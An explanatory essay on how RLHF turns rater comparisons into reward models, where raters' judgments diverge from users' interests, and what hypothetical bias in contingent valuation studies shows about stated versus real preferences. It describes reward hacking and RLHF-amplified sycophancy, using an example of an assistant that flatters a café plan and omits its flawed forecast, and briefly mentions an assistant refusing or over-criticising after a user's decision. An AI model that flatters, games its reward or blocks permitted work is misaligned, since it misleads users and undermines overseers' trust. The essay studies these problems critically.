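# Gaps between stated pairwise judgments and what users actually value

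## How do pairwise judgments shape an AI model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models that continue a text plausibly. Their developers then train them to answer questions, and much of this training has relied on pairwise judgments, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and states which is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of these people are paid raters who usually did not ask the question, while users bring their own questions or tasks and are affected by the answers. RLHF serves users only to the extent that raters' judgments reflect users' interests.

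*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of some 40,000 comparisons built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The dataset includes questions that users asked ChatGPT and later shared online, such as a programmer's request for help with a Python script in early 2023. For a question like this, two language models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. More than a year after the programmer had asked, a recruited rater with software engineering experience compared the two. The rater could search the web but could not consult a language model. The criteria in the guidelines for code included whether the answer had enough comments and followed established coding style. The rater scored the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification.

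Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. The remaining judgments agree very closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which the researchers attribute partly to this filtering. But this figure measures only agreement among raters, and the programmer who asked the question was not one of them. The gap between raters and programmer is wider in longer conversations. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, the researchers replaced its earlier replies with new ones from other models, so a rater may read a follow-up question that the programmer wrote in reaction to a reply that is no longer there.

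### From judgments to scores

Tens of thousands of judgments cannot cover everything an assistant will ever write. Developers therefore use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. The standard way to get from judgments to numbers, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

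P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 0.4 more than B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is σ(0.4) = 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to fit these predictions to the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.51 when the rater chose A and 0.91 when the rater chose B, so unexpected choices change the scores more. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the opposing adjustments balance when A's score is about 0.4 higher.

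Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 100.4 and 100 yield the same prediction as 0.4 and 0, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise data can identify only these differences. Since scores have no natural zero, a high score does not establish that an answer is good. As Lambert notes, both answers in a pair may be wrong, and one will still be preferred.

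The formula also does not account for why a rater chose an answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. A rater might pick the second answer because it is more accurate, because it sounds careful, or just because it is longer.

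The method also combines all raters' choices into one function without distinguishing between raters. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list the method's assumptions: that people have preferences, that any preference can be measured as a quantity, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. The last assumption suits control engineering, where a goal such as using the least energy has a definite best value. They argue that it fits badly when one function has to represent what many different people want.

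### Training against the score

Once the reward model is built, developers have the assistant answer a large set of questions. The reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater needs to read them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this approach, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 questions to build the reward model and then ran this last stage on 31,000.

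The algorithm does not chase the score without limit. What it maximises is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved, and β is the price of moving. Liu and colleagues explain why developers want this brake: the reward model is imperfect, and an assistant that drifts far from its starting point may exploit the flaws in the scores without getting any better.

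The β penalty limits how far the model drifts but does not correct the direction of the drift, so a slight bias in the judgments can become a habit. Suppose the starting model phrases half its answers confidently and half plainly, that both kinds are equally useful, and that raters pick the confident version 60% of the time. The reward model will score confident answers 0.4 higher. Under the objective above, the best possible assistant produces each kind of answer in proportion to its original frequency times e^(score/β). With β at 1, it would sound confident 60% of the time, matching the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, the odds go from 1:1 to e^4:1, about 55 to 1, and the assistant sounds confident in 98% of its answers. Random rater errors favour either answer equally and mostly blur the scores, so they do much less harm than errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

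*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Earlier studies had found that some forms of sycophancy grew after RLHF, but they mostly observed the change and could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. The mathematical result, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, is that if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view score higher on average than its other answers, training will push the model towards endorsement, at least for small amounts of training. The same paper cites evidence that answers matching a user's views are more likely to win in existing preference data.

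Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and strings of rare text fragments that score well because of quirks in the reward model. Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score well on one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

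The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can exploit the quirks of a particular reward model. It is much less sensitive to biases that the raters share, which matter most for users. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of raters, so a shared bias would have raised both scores and looked like progress. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warned in November 2026 that such training rewards high scores over actual help (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

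### Where raters and users differ

Shared tilts can arise wherever raters as a group stand in a different position from users. There are five such places.

| | Rater | User |
|---|---|---|
| Whose question is it? | Someone else's, often from a log | Their own |
| Who bears the result? | Someone else; the pay is for the judgment | The user, who runs the code or follows the advice |
| When does the judgment come? | On reading, before anyone has acted | On reading, or later, once the outcome is clear |
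| What can the person check? | The text, and facts open to a web search | Also whether the answer fits their own case |
| How many answers are in view? | Two, side by side | Usually one |

Economists know the second row best. They call it hypothetical bias, meaning that people's answers can change when nothing depends on them. Raters notice the difference between their situation and a user's. One who worked on Google's AI had to handle material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, this rater told the *Guardian* about picturing "a person sitting in their car finding out that they have bladder cancer" and searching for the text on the rater's screen.

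Raters' ability to check answers depends partly on whom the company hires and what it asks of them. NVIDIA's project required people rating science questions to have a relevant degree. Raters of Google's Gemini assistant had been free to skip questions outside their expertise, but in December 2024 they were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, if the internal guidelines described in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* are accurate. Google has said that such ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, so the two Google cases are better evidence of raters' working conditions than of what went into any model's training. Expertise also has limits, since an oncologist who can spot a wrong dose still cannot learn from the text alone how the treatment went for the person who asked.

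Using judges who didn't write the question may also have an advantage. Lambert mentions an unresolved debate over whether people should judge answers to their own questions, since they may reward an assistant for agreeing with them. Someone else has less reason to do that. Lambert also considers it an open question whether preferences gathered from professionals at work carry over to the eventual users.

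### What developers train on now

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two newer kinds of training. One uses checkable rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests on it. The other uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. An AI judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) applies the criteria one by one and combines the results into a score.

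Recent training recipes rely heavily on these newer sources. DeepSeek's R1, which made checkable rewards popular in 2025, was trained at length on reasoning problems before a final stage that added reward models of general preferences. Lambert describes a pattern that has since spread, in which a developer trains separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning in each domain, then trains a single final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, AI judges and programmatic checks matter in large-scale training.

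The leading developers do not release full training recipes, so the share of training each source accounts for is not public. Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. An AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Yet the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. That rule concerns how reliable the judgments are as a training signal, and it does not settle whether raters as a group lean away from what users would want.

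Checkable rewards avoid the need for a rater for part of the problem. If the programmer's script has a test suite, the tests can show whether the new code passes, regardless of its style. They cannot determine how long the explanation should be, and most medical questions have no test suite. Rubrics cover more of these cases, but their scores are open to the same abuse. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the model from before training. The split persisted when a stronger AI model applied the rubrics. In nearly every row of the table, the rater's column also describes an AI judge, which grades answers to someone else's question before anyone has acted on them.

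The main alternative is to learn from behavioural signals, which are traces of use that developers take as evidence of satisfaction. A user may click a thumbs-up, ask for a new answer, close the tab or write an angry reply. Some products also show users two outputs and record which one they choose, and the image generator Midjourney trains on which of several pictures people select. These signals come from the person who asked and who has to use the answer, which removes the first two differences in the table, but the others can remain. Users often click thumbs-up before they have tried the advice, and they may close the tab because the assistant failed or because it solved their problem.

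## What counts as what users actually value?

Anyone who claims that a thumbs-up or a rater's choice misses what a user values needs an account of what the user values. Economists and philosophers have several, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

Suppose a user with a steady job asks an AI assistant for feedback on a plan for a café. The plan's sales forecast assumes about twice as many customers as the street is likely to bring. The assistant praises the concept and the menu but doesn't mention the forecast. The user enjoys the answer, clicks thumbs-up and returns the next day for help with the lease. A year later the café closes, and the user loses $40,000 in savings. Assume that a candid answer would have prevented the loss by leading the user to drop the plan.

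| Yardstick | What matters | Was the praise a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | What the user picks and comes back to | Yes |
| Experienced wellbeing | How the user feels, moment by moment | Yes that evening; over the year it depends on how good the good months were |
| Informed judgment | What the user would want after understanding the flaw and thinking it over | Probably not |
| Interests | Whether the user's life goes better, whatever the user prefers | Probably not |

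### What the user chose

Economists have usually treated people's choices as the measure of what they value. If a person takes x when y was on offer, the person has "revealed" a preference for x, and x gets the higher utility number. Sen (1977) pointed out in *Rational Fools* that anyone whose choices are consistent therefore maximises utility by definition, whether "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

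Sen raised two objections to inferring people's welfare from their choices. The method ignores other ways to find out what people want, such as asking them. It also assumes that a choice reflects only the chooser's own welfare, which may be just one of several considerations the person is balancing. If the user is opening the café partly to keep a promise to a parent, the decision is poor evidence that the café is good for the user.

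Much AI training infers what people value from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this inference to a formula for "noisily rational" choice, in which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to e^(k·U(c)). U(c) is the option's expected utility, and k is how reliably the person picks the better option. When k is zero, the person chooses at random, and as k grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with k·U as the score. The model assumes that people make only random mistakes. Suppose k is 1 and a candid answer is worth 1 point more to the user than praise, but the pleasure of reading praise adds 1.4 points to its appeal in the moment. The user will pick praise 60% of the time, so the model will score praise 0.4 higher, and nothing in the data will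 show that the candid answer is worth more to the user.

More data on people's choices would not settle what they value, because any record of choices fits many combinations of goals and errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot single out the sensible combination. For example, a person who wants praise and gets it behaves just like a person who wants candour and mistakes praise for it. Telling them apart requires an assumption or evidence from outside the record.

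In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) treat choices as evidence of preferences but ask when to trust them. They distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests, and list five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and costs or benefits that arrive later. In their clearest example, of passive choice, four companies changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after hire, 25% to 43% of employees were enrolled when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when they had to opt out. The new default is unlikely to have changed what most of these employees needed for retirement.

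The café plan meets at least three of the five conditions. Forecasting a year of trade is complex, a first-time owner has had no chance to learn from earlier cafés, and the pleasure comes now while any harm comes later. Praise that keeps a customer coming back also works somewhat like marketing for the assistant. By contrast, Beshears and colleagues see no reason to second-guess a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. A user choosing between two rhymes for a birthday card is in much the same position, so a simple comparison may be enough evidence of what they value.

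### How the user felt

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes an outcome's decision utility, which is its weight in a person's choices, from its experienced utility, which is the pleasure or pain it brings. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so no one could tell from the patient's choices that one toaster hurts.

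For an experience that lasts, they derive a total from the feeling at each moment:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the level of feeling at time t, zero is neutral, and v is a function that never falls as u rises. The formula follows from three conditions. Adding neutral time changes nothing, improving any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one stretch of time with a better one raises the total regardless of what comes before or after. A bad hour next year therefore counts as much as a bad hour tonight. If equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of feeling, v drops out and the total is simply level times time.

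The invented numbers below illustrate this for the café, scoring each hour against how the user would have felt after a candid answer and another year in the old job. Praise makes three hours of the first evening better by 5 points each, for a gain of 15. The closure brings two hours of worry a day for 60 days, each worse by 3 points, for a loss of 360. But if the user was also 2 points happier for two hours a day over 200 days of running the café, that adds 800, and the praise comes out 455 points ahead despite the lost savings. Flattery can therefore score better than candor on experienced wellbeing even when the café fails, but whether it does depends on measurements that no developer has.

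Asking users to look back is not an easy substitute, because memory weighs moments differently. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus 30 seconds more. Their memories depended mainly on the worst moment and the end, and very little on duration. A user whose café has just closed might likewise undercount months of contentment. This is a guess, since the experiments covered short episodes in which people were passive, and the researchers warn that the exact pattern may not extend further.

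People also predict their own feelings badly. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, attribute this to people underestimating how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. The user reading praise is thinking about the café, so they may exaggerate how much it matters.

Even a perfect measure of people's feelings would not settle whether feelings are what should count. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already judged that feelings are the relevant standard. A person may want the truth about a business plan even if it causes more unhappy hours than it prevents.

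### What the user would say on reflection

That thought points to a yardstick built from the user's own judgment, with the misunderstandings removed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, places it among six possible targets for an AI system:

- **Instructions.** The user asked for feedback, and praise is feedback, so the assistant complied.
- **Intentions.** The user probably meant to find out whether the plan would work, though some people who ask for feedback want encouragement.
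- **Revealed preferences.** The thumbs-up and the return visit count in favour of praise.
- **Informed preferences.** These are what the user would want if rational and informed, which here includes knowing about the forecast.
- **Interests.** These are what is best for the user, objectively speaking.
- **Values.** These concern what the assistant morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. If the user's sister also invested in the café, her loss counts too.

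Gabriel argues that using informed preferences would remove many errors, but someone would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences that people actually show. In the café case, this means deciding which facts the user needed and predicting how the user would have reacted to them. A user can also be fully informed and still want something harmful, such as betting the savings despite understanding the forecast perfectly.

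Whether a user endorses something on reflection also depends on when they reflect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's support for a whole course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at some final time T. The user endorses the praise if T is the next morning, probably rejects it if T is a year later, and may be grateful for the push if T is ten years later and a second business has succeeded. Sen noted the underlying problem in 1977, crediting the philosopher Derek Parfit with the point that a person's assessment of their future interests today may differ from their assessment of those interests in the future.

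The assistant may also shape the preferences the user later judges it by. If a year of praise persuades the user that losing money is part of being a founder, the user may look back and approve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying such an induced preference from acting on an informed commitment that is open to revision. On that view, approval counts for more when the user understood the consequences, had other options and could still change course.

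### Interests and the duties of an adviser

Interests do not depend on approval. Gabriel's examples include health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and people disagree about such a list less than one might expect. People also adapt to what they have, which undermines every measure based on existing wants. Interests avoid this problem. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have known mostly misfortune and have become reconciled to it. Similarly, a user who has only used flattering assistants may never think to ask for a more critical one.

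Applying the list to the café still takes judgment, because someone has to weigh the user's gains and losses against each other. The praise damaged the user's financial security, but it may have improved their sense of self-worth for a while, and a year of self-employment may have given them more autonomy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single scale can capture what users value. They argue that some values can't easily be traded off against others, and that preferences change over time, conflict across contexts and grow out of a person's reasons and values. They propose aligning a general assistant with "the normative ideal of an assistant", a standard for the role that the people affected by it negotiate and agree on. A competent adviser who receives a business plan points out an implausible forecast, whether or not the client will enjoy hearing about it. By that standard, the praise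 had already failed on the first evening, and we can judge that without waiting a year or predicting the user's moods.

This proposal is the most practical for a developer, because a reviewer can apply it to the text of an answer. It also leaves the dispute over what users value to whoever writes the standard. Users differ in how blunt they want an adviser to be, and the company that trains the assistant currently also writes the rating guidelines.

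### The case against overriding users

The user with the café plan gave the praise a thumbs-up and came back for more. A critic who says this user really wanted candour is contradicting both the user's words and behaviour, and needs other evidence. Without it, the critic may just be imposing their own taste for caution. Perhaps the user knew the forecast was optimistic, had already decided to take the risk and wanted encouragement. In that case the praise gave the user what they wanted, and the $40,000 was the price of a gamble they had a right to take.

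Economists who document people's mistakes take this reply seriously. Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". Kahneman and colleagues say their findings weaken one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them. The value of freedom and the danger that those in power will abuse their power remain good reasons to leave people alone. Both reasons also apply to a company that sets one policy for millions of users.

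It is fair to ask for other evidence, but people often leave some. Beshears and colleagues suggest looking at what people choose after they have gained experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes them about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. This looks like learning from a mistake, since a preference for paying them would not fade so quickly. Beshears and colleagues would also give some weight to what people say about themselves. About 70% of American smokers say they want to quit, which their purchases alone would not show. In the café case, the user's original request is evidence of this kind, because someone who wants only encouragement has less reason to paste in a sales forecast.

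No single measure is decisive, so Beshears and colleagues think governments should give advice only when the measures tend to agree and people remain free to ignore it. Where the measures conflict, they want the government to withdraw. An assistant that has been asked for feedback cannot withdraw in the same way, because omitting the forecast also influences the decision. Mentioning it gives the user more information without removing any options. The anti-paternalist objection is therefore weak against candour, but much stronger against an assistant that refuses to help with the lease or keeps criticising after the user has said the decision is final.

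### Tests that several yardsticks share

Developers do not have to settle the philosophy before measuring anything, because some tests provide evidence on several yardsticks at once.

Task success means that the answer did what the request was for. An experienced café owner could check whether the feedback on the plan identified the forecast as the main problem. This test is relevant to informed judgment, the user's interests and an adviser's duties. Checking the feedback is better than checking whether the café succeeds, since a weak plan can succeed by luck. The test is less useful when a user just wants company or a pleasant conversation, because there is no definite task.

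Later regret is useful evidence because it comes from the user. A researcher could ask users after a year whether they wish the assistant had answered differently. But people also regret sound decisions that turned out badly, so a fair study would randomly assign users to receive either praise or candid feedback, then ask both groups the same question. It would also need to follow up with users who stopped using the assistant, since they may have the most to regret.

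Checking for informed endorsement takes minutes instead of a year. The researcher shows the user how the forecast compares with the number of people who walk down the street, then asks which feedback the user would rather have received. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) explores a related method, in which a language model guides people through a reflective conversation to help them work out their preferences. If a user who understands the flaw still prefers praise, the critic loses the best reason to override that preference. But a brief explanation may not be enough for the user to understand it. Beshears and colleagues describe employees who were missing out on matching contributions from their employer. A two-page survey taught them how to take advantage of the match but did not lead them to enrol.

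## Do people pay what they say they would pay?

People sometimes don't act on the preferences they state. Economists have measured this since 1972, when Peter Bohm compared what people said they would pay for a good with what others actually paid. Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described good. The answer and the payment are both in dollars, so researchers can calculate the gap between them. The gap is much harder to measure for judgments about an AI assistant's answers.

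### Pricing things that nobody sells

A person may want a stretch of Alaskan coast to stay clean without ever planning to go there. Economists call this passive use value, and no purchase reveals it. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) explains that a government with no figure for such a benefit implicitly treats the coast as priceless if it forbids the harmful activity, or as worthless if it leaves the coast out of its calculations. Contingent valuation offers a figure in between, and the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the method to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act.

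As the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* sets out, most of these surveys have three parts. Respondents first answer questions about their attitudes and habits, which prepare them for the topic. They then read a scenario that describes what would change, who would bring it about and how people would pay, and they say what the change is worth to them. Questions about income, age and so on come last, and help researchers check whether the sample resembles the population. The central question might look like this invented one:

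> Oil tankers now leave this port without an escort. Experts expect one large spill in the next ten years. The state is considering a programme in which two tugs would accompany every tanker and prevent that spill. If the programme goes ahead, your household will pay a one-time tax of $30. Would you vote for it or against it?

Researchers randomly vary the tax from one respondent to the next. Suppose 68% vote for the programme at $10, 50% at $30, 36% at $60 and 20% at $120. The median household is then willing to pay $30. To estimate the mean, a cautious analyst assumes that nobody would pay more than the highest of these prices they would accept. That puts 18% of households at $10, 14% at $30, 16% at $60 and 20% at $120, and the rest at zero:

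0.18 × 10 + 0.14 × 30 + 0.16 × 60 + 0.20 × 120 = $39.60

The households at $120 contribute $24 of the mean, so a few careless yeses at this top price can change it a lot. The analyst then multiplies the mean by the number of households to value the whole programme.

Billions of dollars came to depend on this method after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill released more than 250,000 barrels of crude oil and fouled 1,300 miles of shoreline, according to *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012). The state of Alaska paid for a survey by Carson and others, who used a 39-page questionnaire plus maps, photographs and show cards. They estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another team estimated the direct loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million, so almost all of the estimated public loss came from what people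 said in interviews. After seeing the survey results, Exxon settled for about $3 billion, roughly two thirds of it for response and restoration work.

Exxon also held a conference on research it had sponsored for the case, and the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. The US government responded by setting up a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, usually called the NOAA panel after the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-conducted surveys could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". For lawsuits, it recommended in-person interviews by professionals, careful sampling and a check that people's answers change with the size of what they are buying.

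### The same question with and without a bill

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers usually recruit two similar groups and offer both the same good. One group must pay if they agree to buy, while the other answers the same question knowing that they will neither pay nor receive anything. The goods have ranged from hunting permits to strawberries, and one 1995 experiment offered an electric juicer to members of a church group. If the hypothetical group says they would pay $13.50 on average and the paying group pays $10, the ratio of hypothetical to real payment is 1.35.

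Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found 59 studies that reported both stated and actual values, and kept 28. They required values in money and the same procedure in both conditions. They excluded studies of the compensation people would accept for a loss because there were too few to analyse. An earlier meta-analysis had included a study with two ratios of stated to actual value above 25, but that study compared answers to an open question with bids in an auction, so some of the gap may have come from the change of procedure.

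The 28 studies yielded 83 ratios, from 0.76 to 25.08. Their median is 1.35 and their mean is 2.60. Both figures are right, because a few ratios are enormous. The ten largest average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54:

(10 × 10.3 + 73 × 1.54) / 83 ≈ 2.60

Reports that people overstate by a third and reports that they overstate more than twofold may therefore describe the same data, the first using the median and the second the mean. The median is the better guide to an ordinary study, but the mean shows the risk of spending money on the strength of a single survey, which could be one of the ten. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would identify those ten in advance, and thought it premature to dismiss them as flukes.

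In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) later collected 462 ratios from 87 studies, about half of them on private goods and half on public ones. Some of the studies used techniques meant to reduce the bias, such as a script warning respondents about it.

| Data | Ratios | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
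| Same data, no correction technique | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Same data, with a correction technique | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

The third row is the most relevant to a plain question with no correction, and it implies that the typical overstatement is nearer 60% than 35%. The two overall medians are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Atozou and colleagues included papers from the earlier meta-analyses. In their 2019 draft, they describe people as overstating "by a factor of two", which matches the mean.

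No single divisor can correct every survey result. The NOAA panel suggested dividing by two, according to Murphy and colleagues' 2003 working paper. But halving a result with the median ratio of 1.35 would leave it about a third too low, and halving one with a ratio of 10 would leave it at five times the actual amount. Tailoring the correction requires a reliable account of what makes the ratio large, and the meta-analyses disagree about that. Atozou and colleagues compare six earlier meta-analyses. Bias was lower for private goods than for public goods in three of them and higher in one, while another detected no clear difference.

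The most stable pattern Murphy and colleagues found is that the ratio of stated to actual payment rises with the amount stated. Their model predicts a ratio of about 1 when people say they would pay $10, 1.5 when they say $21.50 and 2 when they say $32.50. Part of this rise may come from the arithmetic, because a survey in which people happened to exaggerate a lot will have both a high stated amount and a high ratio, even if people do not exaggerate more about expensive goods than cheap ones.

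Hypothetical answers also vary more from person to person. In an addendum to the 2005 meta-analysis, Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) compared the spread of values in most of the same studies and found that the standard deviation with real payment was, on average, about two thirds of the hypothetical one. Some of this follows from the overstatement, since doubling everyone's figure also doubles the distances between them. Consistent with this, the spread fell most with real payment in the studies where the average also fell most.

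People can also understate what they would pay. Ehmke, Lusk and List (2008), in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, held real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Indiana, Kansas and Niger. The size of the bias differed by place, and participants in Niger significantly understated what they would pay.

### Surveys that matched behaviour

Carson doubts that these experiments reveal much about a serious survey. In many of them, researchers repeatedly told one group that its answers were purely hypothetical. In a good contingent valuation survey, respondents learn that the government may act on the results and that everyone would then have to pay. Respondents who believe this have a reason to answer as they would vote.

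Some evidence supports Carson. In 1996 Carson, Flores and others collected 83 studies in which researchers had valued the same good both by survey and from behaviour. To value a fishing lake from behaviour, researchers might look at travel. Anglers who live farther away pay more to get there, so the number of trips at each distance gives a demand curve. For clean air, researchers might use the extra price of houses in cleaner districts. Across 616 comparisons, survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones, and the median was 0.75. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.78.

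This test is in some ways looser than the cash experiments. Nobody observes the true value of a fishing trip, so analysts who estimate it from travel have to make assumptions, such as how much money an hour of the angler's travel time is worth. A ratio of 0.89 therefore compares two estimates, either of which may be wrong. Carson also reports a clear publication bias in this literature. Published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, so people on either side can find studies to cite. The comparison covers only goods that people use, so it cannot check surveys about a coast that respondents will never visit, even though governments need surveys most in such cases.

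Public votes come closer to that case. In *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, Johnston (2006) surveyed a community about a local public project before officials had scheduled or announced a referendum on it. The later referendum was binding and offered the same good with the same information. Johnston compared the survey answers with the vote totals and found "no evidence of hypothetical bias", according to the abstract of *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*.

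The timing is a strength, because respondents could not just repeat a position they had taken in a campaign. Still, this was one vote in one community, and totals can match even when individuals change their minds, as long as the changes cancel out. Carson mentions a few other American studies in which the survey and the ballot used nearly the same wording, and cites Kling and colleagues as concluding that the survey results compare well with the votes. The surveys even understate support if researchers count undecided respondents as opponents, as is standard.

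### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Even an accurate total is of little use if people would have named the same total for something much larger or smaller. Critics call this scope insensitivity, and their best-known example is a survey by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, reprinted in 2010 as *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*. Three groups of shoppers in a mall said what they would pay to prevent birds from dying in oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. All three were willing to pay about the same. They may have had a sum in mind for helping the environment and offered it whatever the question described.

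In rebuttal, Carson points out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%" of the bird population in the first version, "less than 1%" in the second and "about 2%" in the third. Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have given the same flat answers. In a replication at the same kind of location, Michael Hanemann described losses of 1% and 10%, and people offered significantly more to prevent the larger one.

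The rebuttal holds for respondents who care whether the population survives. It is weaker for those who care about each bird's suffering, since 200,000 dying birds involve a hundred times as much suffering as 2,000. Hanemann's result has the same limit, because it shows that people respond to the share of a population affected, but not whether they respond to the number. The original survey cannot distinguish people who ignored the quantity from people who reasonably decided that a small share of a large population mattered little.

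By 1997 Carson had found 30 studies in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger version of a good and gave significantly different answers. Two of these were large in-person surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia. In both, respondents said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger version. These results refute the claim that respondents always ignore quantity, but they don't establish how often respondents ignore it. Carson says this tends to happen when the good is a reduction in a small risk, or when one programme has several outputs, such as protection for different endangered species.

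Such a test is also easy to pass. With enough respondents, the difference between $30 for a small reserve and $33 for one ten times the size would be statistically significant. Whitehead (2015), in *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, distinguishes statistically detectable differences from ones large enough to matter economically. Theory does not determine how large the difference should be. The tenth lake a person protects is probably worth less to them than the first, and people may doubt that a government can deliver a very large project.

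Some critics therefore want a stricter check, in which the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. One group says what it would pay to protect two lakes, and a second says what it would pay to protect only the first. A third group imagines that it has already bought protection for the first lake, then says what it would pay to protect the second. The second and third amounts should add up to the first. Whitehead considers this a useful consistency test but objects to the imagined purchase it depends on. Values for ordinary goods can also fail to add up, as Bateman and others found in 1997 when they ran the check on students with coffee and pizza.

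Carson uses the pizza result to defend surveys, since it would be odd to hold them to a standard that real purchases fail. But the same result also weakens real purchases as a benchmark. If people value pizza inconsistently, a survey and a purchase can agree without either reflecting a settled preference.

### "Hopeless" or merely difficult

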